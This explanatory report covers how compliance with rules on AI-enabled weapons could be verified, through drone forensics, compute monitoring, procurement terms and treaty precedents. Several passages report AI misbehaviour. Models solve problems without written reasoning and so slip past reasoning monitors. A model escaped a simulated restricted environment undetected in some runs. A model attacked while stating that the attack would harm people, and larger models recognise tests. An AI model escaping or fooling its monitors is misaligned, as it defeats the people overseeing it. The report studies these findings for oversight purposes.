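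A language model can write out its reasoning, which looks like a much fuller explanation but may leave out what determined the answer. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that safety monitoring can fail when this reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

Newer models also rely less on written reasoning. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. An adviser with this ability could work out much of a plan without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

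Asking the model directly is no more reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked, it stated that an attack would harm real people.

Explanations still matter in diplomacy, and the UN negotiating text refers to explainability and traceability. Fujimoto and Benz point out that states usually settle a misunderstanding by discussing evidence until they agree on what happened. If an AI-enabled weapon causes an accident and its owner can neither explain the failure nor promise that it will not recur, the other side has less reason to believe it was an accident. An explanation that helps calm such a crisis may still be too weak to prove compliance.

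*Navigating the black box* (Hernandez, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that any governance of drones that depends on understanding their internal workings faces significant challenges. The alternative is to set rules for the system's inputs and outputs.

### Verdiesen's Glass Box framework

*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposed turning moral values into explicit rules for an AI system's inputs and outputs, and monitoring whether the system follows them. Ilse Verdiesen adapted the idea to military drones in her doctoral research in the Netherlands. Her Glass Box framework is a procedure for setting rules and checking that they are followed. It is unrelated to Gubrud and Altmann's glass box, which is a recording device.

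Verdiesen treats the drone as a black box and assumes nobody can contact it in flight. Before the mission, the people responsible translate general values, such as lawfulness, into rules that someone can check by observation. After landing, a person compares the recorded flight path with the rules and reports any violation at the debriefing. The lessons then go into the rules for the next mission. The operator must also follow rules, such as obtaining authorisation before take-off.

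The first three rules in the table come from her worked example, a surveillance drone. The last was added to show what would change if the drone were armed.

| Rule | What a reviewer would need | Can the reviewer check it without opening the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the area of operation | The flight path and a map | Yes |
| Do not enter the restricted zone | The flight path and a map | Yes |
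| Avoid the area of electronic warfare threat | The flight path and the threat map issued before take-off | Yes |
| Attack only military targets | The drone's images and evidence from the site | Only by judging each attack separately |

The framework works well for rules about place and procedure. Aler Tubella and colleagues write that following the rules can guarantee that a system adheres to the underlying value, but this is true only if the rules capture the value completely. A drone could stay inside its assigned area for the whole flight and still attack an ambulance there. Verdiesen took her rules from existing military practice. She had also studied people's values but did not take the harder step of translating them into checkable rules. The framework is still a concept that needs validation.

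Verdiesen designed the process for a military organisation to use on itself. If it were used as treaty evidence, the state would hold both the flight data and the rules, and could redraw a zone after a violation. If Gubrud and Altmann's device stored a hash of the rules before take-off and another of the flight path after landing, the treaty body could later detect changes to either. Nobody can carry out the post-landing check for a drone that explodes on its target.

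A monitor could instead enforce some rules during the flight. A short program in an open zone might block the release of a missile outside agreed coordinates, and inspectors could read the whole program. But the program would depend on satellite navigation, which an enemy can falsify. Another monitor might check inputs and block an attack when the image was too dark or too unlike the training images. Darkness is easy to measure, but detecting an unfamiliar image usually takes another trained model, which may also fail in new conditions.

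A simple monitor could block any message that an AI adviser at a headquarters addresses directly to a weapon. It could not apply a rule against recommending disproportionate attacks, because that requires understanding the advice. Developers therefore often use one language model to monitor another. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

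In one experiment, AISI tested whether a model could break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor saw its actions but not its reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that a version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, in the environment with the weakest protection, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. Earlier models had succeeded in less than 15% of their attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. An AI adviser that can only write text has fewer ways to act, but its text may do damage if officers follow it.

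### Monitoring computing power

Because behaviour is hard to verify, Fujimoto and Benz suggest instead monitoring the computing power that each participating state uses to develop military AI, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material. The states would build a tamper-resistant system to do this. Computing power is measurable, and monitoring only military projects would spare civilian research. If more computing power reliably meant more danger, a treaty could limit it.

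Fujimoto and Benz hypothesise that computing power tracks specific risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally, and they call for experiments to test this. For a drone's recogniser, a rough calculation suggests that the hypothesis is wrong. The calculation compares the computing needed to train a small recogniser and a large language model. It assumes that the recogniser needs 10 billion operations to process one picture and about three times as many to learn from it, and that it trains on 100,000 pictures, seeing each one 100 times. The language model has 70 billion weights and trains on 15 trillion words or parts of words, each of which takes six operations per weight by a common estimate.

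```
Recogniser:      10 billion × 3 × 100,000 × 100    = 3 × 10^17 operations
Language model:  6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion      = 6.3 × 10^24 operations
```

Training the language model takes about 21 million times as much computation as training the recogniser. A single graphics card performing 10 trillion useful operations a second could train the recogniser in a little over eight hours. No monitoring system could find every job of that size, and a computation limit low enough to cover it would also cover a student's project. Once the recogniser exists, a state can copy it to 10,000 drones without further training.

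A limit on computing power might make drones more dangerous to civilians. Larger recognisers are often more accurate, so a state that had to meet the limit might choose a smaller one that made more mistakes.

The hypothesis is more plausible for headquarters advisers. Training a large language model from scratch requires a data centre, which is hard to hide. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites evidence that larger models are better at recognising tests, so at least one relevant risk increases with computing power. Fujimoto and Benz's evidence on escalation doesn't establish a trend in either direction. Xu and colleagues found dangerous behaviour in newer models too, but neither experiment, as Fujimoto and Benz describe it, measured how the danger changed with the computing power used in training.

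Monitoring only military projects would also leave a large gap. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that many military systems rely on models and tools from civilian research. An army could adapt a finished civilian model with a small fraction of the computing power used to train it, and the military monitors would record only the adaptation. To close the gap, states would have to monitor civilian data centres as well, which Fujimoto and Benz had hoped to avoid.

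## Evidence from the battlefield and from captured weapons

Glass boxes, open zones and software hashes reveal nothing about a weapon that a state never registered. To find such a weapon, the treaty body would need evidence that the state does not control, such as footage of strikes and wreckage.

Kallenborn argues that arms control has focused on production because nuclear, chemical and biological weapons need special materials, equipment and skills. A simple autonomous weapon needs only basic programming, and hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. He therefore proposes looking for forbidden weapons during or after combat and punishing their use. He does not expect this to stop every violation, but thinks it might deter the worst ones.

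David Sully, who runs a London AI company and once worked for the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, told a UN conference in 2025 that AI-guided weapons lack the forensic signatures of nuclear arms, according to Global Issues' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'*. He sees this as a serious obstacle to verification. Kallenborn's signs are all indirect, and most have an innocent explanation.

### Signs in the way drones fly

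Sensors might record a drone reacting faster than a person could. People take about a fifth of a second to respond to even a simple signal, and an operator must also wait for the video and decide whether to attack. If a truck left a barn and a drone turned towards it within a tenth of a second, a machine must have started the turn. But an operator might have chosen that truck before it entered the barn and left the drone to follow it.

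Drones may also dodge automatically. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) cites a report that Russia had begun training its V2U to evade Ukrainian interceptors. A quick swerve shows that the drone can fly itself, but not that it chooses its own targets. A cheating state could also program its drones to wait two seconds before attacking.

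Flight paths can also suggest that a person was in control. In April 2026, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* examined reports that Russia's Lancet drones had hit fast-moving Ukrainian naval drones, apparently with AI guiding the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who assessed the strike footage thought the manoeuvres looked more like a human operator's.

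The number of drones in an attack is another sign of autonomy. If hundreds attack at once, Kallenborn considers it unlikely that each has its own operator. But he concedes that drones following pre-programmed GPS routes could look much the same, and arms controllers have shown little concern about autonomous navigation. TurDef's *Single-drone era ends as STM tests live swarm strike* describes a Turkish live-fire test in which 20 Kargu drones flew to the area under one operator's supervision, split into three groups and struck simultaneously. The targets were designated, so a person may have chosen all of them beforehand.

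Drones that change their behaviour in response to events cannot be following only a fixed route. In May 2025, seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, said they apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and dived. CSIS treats the incident as evidence that the drones selected targets autonomously and made decisions as a group.

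That conclusion is too strong. CSIS itself reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 still contained modems for the mobile phone network, and Long War Journal notes that an operator could fly the drone manually over such a link. Operators might have seen the market on their screens and redirected the drones. Operators may now be guiding long-range drones in the same way. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia is using cameras and mesh networks, in which drones relay signals for one another, to strike Kyiv precisely.

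### Signs in the wreckage

Kallenborn considers a drone's inability to receive remote commands strong evidence that it operated autonomously. For the V2U, this evidence depends on whether the drone has a modem. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a version with a modem and a Ukrainian SIM card. Beskrestnov later reported at least three V2Us with no modem, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. CSIS dates the change to October and November.

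Nobody could have ordered those drones to attack during the flight. But a drone flying to fixed coordinates does not need a receiver either, so investigators must also show that a drone could choose a target. They reportedly found YOLOv5, a neural network that recognises objects in images, in the V2U.

A working receiver does not prove that anyone used it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's claim about a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten Ukrainian drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers in what their makers called "Terminator mode". Kyiv has not confirmed the test. If the account is true, a captured drone of this type would have contained a receiver.

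Kallenborn acknowledges that the presence of an AI chip is inconclusive. UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* lists the contents of a recovered Shahed but says that the use of AI to change course or evade air defences is unconfirmed. The chip might only help the drone navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated this way in the 1980s.

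Kallenborn regards the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a weapon is not autonomous, but this does not hold for cheap drones that run small models on ordinary processors.

Flight logs and stored video could reveal more than any component. They might show the route, what the camera recorded and whether a command arrived before the final dive. A log without a late command would not settle whether a person chose the target, because the operator might have done so before jamming cut the link. Investigators would need to establish when the drone locked on and what caused it to.

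### How several signs add up

Investigators would usually have to combine signs. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 strikes had no human order, and that a certain sign appears in 80% of those strikes but also in 5% of the 9,900 lawful ones. The sign would then appear in 80 strikes without a human order and 495 lawful ones, so only about 14% of the strikes showing it would lack an order. If a second sign had the same rates and was independent of the first within each group, about 72% of the strikes showing both would lack an order.

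```
One sign:    80 violations, 495 lawful strikes  →  14% are violations
Two signs:   64 violations,  25 lawful strikes  →  72% are violations
```

Several signs together are much stronger evidence than one only if they have separate innocent explanations. A drone that navigates by sight probably has a camera, a capable processor and stored terrain images, so finding all three proves little more than finding one.

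### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known allegation of an autonomous attack rests on a few sentences in a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case prepared by Rešlová, reproduces the text. The panel described an offensive a year earlier by forces affiliated with Libya's Government of National Accord, which Turkey supported. It wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target.

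The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. This describes what the weapons could do without a link but does not establish whether they had one during the attacks. The word "or" also leaves it unclear which weapons hit whom. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) observed that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone.

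Experts read the passage differently. In a Verge article included in Rešlová's case, Kallenborn said the passage "heavily implies" the use of machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London agreed that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but saw no proof that it had been. He noted that the same fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which made it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

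Turkey denied the allegation. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Ismail Demir, head of the country's defence industry agency, said that the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for issuing the final order and that there was "no possibility" of such an attack. TurDef added that the allegations came from people whose names were confidential. Demir's response does not fully answer the allegation, because the panel attributed the offensive to Libyan forces, who may not have followed Turkish procedures.

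STM, the Kargu-2's manufacturer, has made conflicting statements about the weapon. Before the report, it advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", according to the ICRC's *Loitering munitions legal rules for autonomy in weapon systems* (2023). Afterwards, it maintained that an operator fully performs the weapon's missions. Neither statement is good evidence of what happened in Libya, since a company may exaggerate in its advertising and has an interest in denying an unlawful attack.

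An intact Kargu-2 would probably not have shown whether it had been used autonomously. Kallenborn told The Verge that one used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Investigators would have needed the log of a particular flight or a record from the operator's console.

### The Zaporizhzhia drone

Investigators had much more evidence after the Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap type made largely of foam and plywood. CSIS explains that the operator of an ordinary Molniya chooses a target, and the drone then homes in on a moving shape without recognising what it is. Ukrainian experts concluded that the drones used in Zaporizhzhia chose their final targets themselves.

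According to Meduza, about six drones flew in the fatal group and none was transmitting radio signals. Radio silence means that no operator was receiving live video. A drone can still receive commands without transmitting, but the missing antennas rule that out. The Nvidia computer in the fatal drone was unencrypted. It held images of the terrain, as well as code that, the experts said, showed which kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack.

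Most of these findings would also fit a drone that navigates by camera to fixed coordinates. Such a drone needs a computer and terrain images but no antenna, and it sends no signals. Only the target-recognition code points clearly to a machine choosing what to hit, so the evidence that the weapon was autonomous depends heavily on that code.

The code is also among the findings least confirmed by outsiders. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters the wreckage of two other drones from the attack, but the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Nvidia confirmed that the modules were its own, which supports the account of the hardware but not of the software. The Insider adds that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby, so its intended target, reportedly a propane tank, is inferred from the software and the flight path.

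The evidence for autonomy is still considerably stronger than in Libya, because it includes physical remains, a known time and place, and software that investigators say they have read. But even proof of autonomy might not show that the attack would break a treaty. A person had chosen the petrol station, and Russia could argue that this choice counted as the order even if the drone chose the tank.

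### From a wreck to a request for records

Findings like these would justify requesting the sealed records of a strike even if they fell far short of proving a violation. The treaty body would give the suspected owner the time and place of the strike, ask which registered drone was involved and request its engagement record. The table shows how the treaty body might judge the answer if investigators had recovered a drone with no receiver.

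| The state's answer | What the treaty body could conclude |
|---|---|
| A record of an operator ordering the attack during the flight | The record is false or belongs to another drone, unless the wreck has lost its receiver |
| A record of a person entering fixed coordinates before launch | This is consistent with the wreck, unless the drone's software could choose a different target |
| No record | The suspicion grows, but a failed recorder remains possible |
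| A denial that the drone belonged to the state | Investigators must first establish whose drone it was |

Civilian components are of limited use in establishing who owned a weapon. Organisations such as Conflict Armament Research trace weapon parts to their origins, but Nvidia told the New York Times that it could not track each module after resellers had sold it. Markings can help date a component. Ukrainian intelligence found that a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile dated from March 2025, according to The Insider. A distinctive airframe, the direction of flight and similar wrecks elsewhere would be better evidence of who launched a drone.

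A request based on the Libyan allegation would have been much harder to make. The quoted passage describes a campaign and gives no time or place for any single Kargu-2 strike, so the treaty body could not have specified which record to request. A treaty would also have to specify whether the supplier or the force using the drones must keep the records. Otherwise, Turkey and the Libyan government could each have referred investigators to the other.

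### Encryption, self-destruction and custody

Kallenborn warns that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves to keep their secrets from an enemy. If the module's storage in the Zaporizhzhia case had been encrypted, investigators might have had only hardware that could equally have belonged to a drone following a fixed route. The state would have a legitimate reason to encrypt, so unreadable storage would not prove guilt.

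One-way drones usually destroy much of the evidence when they explode. Ukrainian officials said that some of the AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, which is why they could be examined closely. A state could reduce such failures or add a charge that destroys the computer. Recovered drones are also not a random sample, because a type that rarely fails or rarely gets shot down will seldom reach a laboratory.

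The side that recovers a drone is often the accused state's enemy and has a motive to tamper with it. That side could remove a modem or plant target-recognition code, which is easier if the drone's storage is unencrypted, though the lack of encryption also helps investigators read the software. A missing part is weaker evidence than one that is present, because an explosion may have torn it off, so Beskrestnov's three V2Us without modems are more persuasive than one would have been.

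Careful handling would reduce these doubts. INTERPOL has published a framework for police and forensic laboratories dealing with drone incidents, and a treaty could set similar rules. Whoever found a drone would photograph it in place, copy its storage, hash the copy and invite neutral experts to examine the original, although these steps would not reveal earlier tampering.

If the accused state had already deposited a hash of its drone software with the treaty body, investigators could compare it with a hash of the software in the wreck. A match would make it almost impossible for the state to claim that its enemy had written the program. If the hashes differed, that would prove less, since either side might have changed the software. For an unregistered drone there would be no hash to compare, and the accusation would be most convincing if neutral investigators recovered several similar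 drones themselves.

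## Company secrecy and competition for military contracts

A government might agree to open its weapons to inspectors without having the right to do so, because private companies often own the software and the armed forces may have bought only a licence to use it. Companies also have reason to resist inspection, since their competitors would like to see how their products work.

### Who owns the software and who may see it

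The Brennan Center for Justice report *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes how little Congress and the public know about the AI systems the Pentagon buys. It also questions whether the Pentagon itself has the data it would need to vet proprietary systems and monitor their performance. If the Pentagon lacks this data, it could not provide it to a treaty body.

Competition for military contracts gives companies a reason to keep the details of their AI models secret. In mid-2025, the Pentagon signed separate contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, according to *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026). Buying from all four protects the Pentagon if one product fails. But a company that reveals how its model works, or where it fails, may help the other three win the next contract.

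Official secrecy adds to the problem. Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, notes that classification keeps independent evaluators from the data they need, and that the government can invoke state secrets to keep failures out of court. Companies can therefore cite classification when they refuse to answer questions, and officials can cite the companies' trade secrets.

Procurement terms can restrict disclosure too. Under long-standing US defence rules, officials normally buy commercial software under the licence the seller offers the public, and they may not demand technical information that the seller doesn't usually provide. These rules suit word processors better than models that help to choose targets. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Swedish institute SIPRI, lists commercial sensitivity among the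 obstacles to turning principles for military AI into practical requirements.

More of this software now comes from civilian products. Toh and Ayoub report that in January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for technology that directs drone swarms on a commander's orders. One successful team, led by the company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to translate spoken commands into machine-readable instructions.

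Inspectors tracing an order through such a system would find a closed model between the commander and the drones. The design would fail under Mittelsteadt's method because the model could issue an instruction that nobody had spoken. The designers could fix this by showing the commander the translated order on an open console and requiring a signature before it went out. OpenAI would then not need to show inspectors a model that it also sells to civilian customers.

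### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using a platform that runs Anthropic's model Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The platform, Palantir's Maven system, brings the military's data together and helps officers find and choose targets.

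The public evidence for Claude's part in the campaign is thin. George Washington University's *Anthropic's Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) attributes the claim to two unnamed sources and says the Pentagon had not explained how it was using the model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. Manson and Chang (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, see this as part of a wider gap in what AI executives know about the tools they sell to the military. Amodei still maintained that the use did not break his company's rules. Amnesty International USA quotes him as saying that "a human made that final call, not Claude". But if Anthropic cannot see what Claude did, it cannot confirm from its own records that a person made the decision.

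Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. Amnesty reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee had tried to force their release with a bill that would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he complied.

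The table shows how the evidence about such a strike might be divided among the organisations involved. This division is inferred from each organisation's role, since none has published a full account.

| Organisation | What it probably has | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model's weights, training data and test results | The questions officers asked and the answers they got |
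| Palantir | The software that connects the model to military data and to its users | The officers' reasons for accepting a target |
| US military | The intelligence, the target list and the orders | The model's weights and training data |

The military, Palantir and Anthropic could all truthfully say that they did not know whether the model had contributed to the mistake. An investigator would need the military's logs to see what Claude had suggested, Palantir's software to see which data Claude had received, and perhaps Anthropic's help to reproduce the answer with the same version of the model. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, and the mistake might not have broken a rule that only required a person to order each attack. If the rule also required that person to judge the target independently, the treaty body would have to check compliance using evidence divided among the military and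 the two companies.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the later court opinion at length, Hegseth ordered officials in January to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March, he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

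The government argued that a supplier with this much influence over its product could make it fail when the military needed it. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also mentioned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

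Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". It defended its limits by arguing that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company also accused the government of punishing it for its views on AI safety. Its lawyer argued in May that the Pentagon could simply choose not to buy the model if it disliked it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

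Hegseth had acted under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on each. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The second law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt it or deny its use. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

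The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also found that the lack of a kill switch did not settle the matter, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at subversion by deception, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court.

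On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

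Like a treaty inspector, the Pentagon depended on software that it could not fully read and that someone else might change. Checking a hash of the weights each time the model started would reveal any change to a version the Pentagon had already accepted, but not a refusal that Anthropic had trained into that version. To find such refusals, the Pentagon would have to test every new version, and even thorough testing might miss one that occurred only in rare circumstances.

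The ruling might also make manufacturers wary of adding safeguards on their own initiative. A command checkpoint that blocks firing orders from an AI restricts what a weapon can do. If a manufacturer built one in and refused to remove it, officials could object much as they did to Claude's restrictions. The court was not considering such a device and may see a difference, but a manufacturer would face much less risk if the government had ordered the checkpoint.

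### Krishnan's case for enforced transparency

The political scientist Armin Krishnan argues that disclosure should not be left to companies or their customers. His book chapter *Enforced Transparency* compares autonomous weapons with biological ones. Weapons that rely on deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks, may be unpredictable and impossible to control, like a released pathogen. He therefore looks for lessons in the Biological Weapons Convention.

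Krishnan proposes safety and design standards for AI, confidence-building measures that would open up research and development, and a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. He argues that enforced international transparency would make AI better and safer, including in military use, and that this would improve strategic stability.

The comparison between AI-enabled weapons and biological weapons is only partly convincing, because a pathogen can spread from person to person after an attack, while a drone cannot reproduce. The two are more alike before an attack, because in both fields the same laboratories, skills and equipment serve peaceful and military purposes, and private companies own much of the work.

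The Biological Weapons Convention is also an odd model for enforcement, because it has no inspection system. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information each year about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but for decades fewer than half of them usually did so. Such voluntary exchanges could not by themselves provide the enforcement mentioned in Krishnan's title, which would require giving states a right to inspect and companies some assurance that their secrets would be protected.

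### Two treaties and the secrets of private plants

In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol that would add inspections. Their chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a full draft by 2001, but the United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence work and confidential business information. US drug companies had lobbied against routine visits to their plants.

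Commercial secrecy was therefore one reason for the failure, but not the only one. Negotiators also disagreed about which laboratories states should declare and how easily a state could block an inspection. Some developing countries wanted to loosen export controls that Western governments wanted to keep. Even a perfect method of protecting trade secrets would not have resolved these disputes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, shows that private industry can live with inspectors. The organisation that runs it inspects more than 200 commercial plants in a normal year. Its rules for challenge inspections, which one member can demand at short notice on another's territory, include a procedure called managed access. The inspected state may:

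- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment or displays
- log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present
- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.

A state that holds something back must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. No member is known to have demanded a challenge inspection, so the full procedure is untested in a real dispute. Routine inspections have their own confidentiality rules, and there is much more experience with them.

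Chemical inspectors often know what they are looking for, so they can use an instrument to check for a listed nerve agent without revealing a company's pesticide recipe. Biological inspectors have a harder task, because a vaccine plant may have good reason to keep a dangerous organism and could grow a large quantity from a small sample. Drone software poses a similar problem, since the same recognition model can be used in a lawful drone or an autonomous one.

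Open zones would make the secrecy question more like the one in chemical inspections. At a drone factory, inspectors could trace the path an order takes to the missile while the owner covered the screens that showed the recognition model. They could hash the closed software without reading it and choose at random which drones to examine. If the owner refused to open a compartment, it would have to offer other evidence that no wire inside led to the missile. The procedure would not work for one-way drones, because inspectors would need to see their steering software.

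The chemical industry also had a commercial reason to support its treaty. Members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members, so American producers stood to lose exports if their government stayed out. Drug companies had no similar reason to welcome the biological protocol, which would have required them to accept visits and given them few benefits.

### What buyers could require

Governments can use contracts to get access to what they buy without waiting for a treaty. Goussac and Boulanin point out that a contract determines what a supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for failures. They recommend that armed forces write explicit, testable requirements before inviting bids. They also want governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test procedures. A company could then design for inspection from the start and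 include the cost in its price.

Logging would be the easiest requirement to add. For a system like Maven, the supplier would have to record each suggestion, the version of the model that made it, the data it used and what the officer did next. The military should hold these logs on its own computers so that it would not lose access to them in a dispute with a supplier. For the logs to be useful to a treaty body, the software would also have to hash each entry when it was made.

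Inspection rights would have to cover every company involved. If the Pentagon had such rights only against Palantir, it might be unable to examine a model that Palantir had licensed from Anthropic. Contracts can require the main supplier to pass the same terms on to its subcontractors. They would also have to let the government share agreed parts of the system with foreign inspectors, which an ordinary right to inspect for its own purposes would not cover. Adding that permission after the contract is signed could be expensive.

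A standard interface would require every supplier to send firing instructions in the same published format through the same kind of checkpoint. Inspectors would have fewer designs to learn, and the buyer could replace one company's model with another's more easily. US law has already required major weapon programmes to use modular designs with open interfaces, as far as practicable, since 2019. A company that profits from being hard to replace would have reason to resist the standard. The standard would also have to cover physical connections, since a supplier could comply with the format and still leave a second connection to the missile that bypasses the checkpoint.

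Outside auditors could examine code that a company would never give to a rival or a foreign government. They would need security clearance and enough technical skill, and they could report only whether the system met the agreed requirements. Such an audit might satisfy a parliament, but a foreign government would trust it less if the state under suspicion had chosen and paid the auditor. The treaty body could draw up a list of acceptable firms, or pair a national auditor with one from a neutral country.

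All these terms work only if the buyer wants to use them. Goussac and Boulanin say armed forces should maintain their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, but Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons and assess risks to civilians. The buyer also has a conflict of interest, because under a treaty it is the party that might be cheating, and it could waive a clause whenever inspection became inconvenient. Procurement terms can ensure that evidence exists and that a government is legally free to share it, but they cannot make the government share it.

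Strict contract terms may drive away companies with needed expertise. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that governments depend on companies' knowledge but benefit less from it when they control the companies tightly. They find that the United States has moved repeatedly between looser and tighter control of autonomous weapons development. When a government strongly wants both expertise and control, they expect it to choose binding rules backed by monitoring and penalties. Inspection terms would fit that pattern, but companies with large civilian markets could respond by giving up military work.

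### Whether a common rule would protect the first to disclose

Suppose two equally good companies compete for a contract that would bring a profit of $100 million. If neither opens its software, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one opens its software, that company's chance falls to 30%, because its rival learns from the software and the buyer sees its faults first. The table gives each company's expected profit in millions of dollars. The numbers are invented.

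| | B keeps its software secret | B opens its software |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its software secret | A 50, B 50 | A 70, B 30 |
| A opens its software | A 30, B 70 | A 50, B 50 |

A earns $20 million more by keeping its software secret, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So neither will open its software voluntarily. But if a rule made both open their software, each would still expect $50 million. The rule would remove the penalty for going first, and the buyer would get software it could inspect.

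Real competitors are seldom equal. If A's secret technology gave it a 60% chance of winning, and openness reduced this to 50%, the rule would cost A $10 million and B would gain the same amount. The most advanced company would therefore have the strongest reason to oppose the rule. A small company might also oppose it if it could not afford the audits. Governments could reduce the advanced company's objection by requiring disclosure only to inspectors and auditors, who would have to keep what they saw from competitors. Limiting disclosure to the firing path would reduce the objection further, because a company's advantage rarely lies there.

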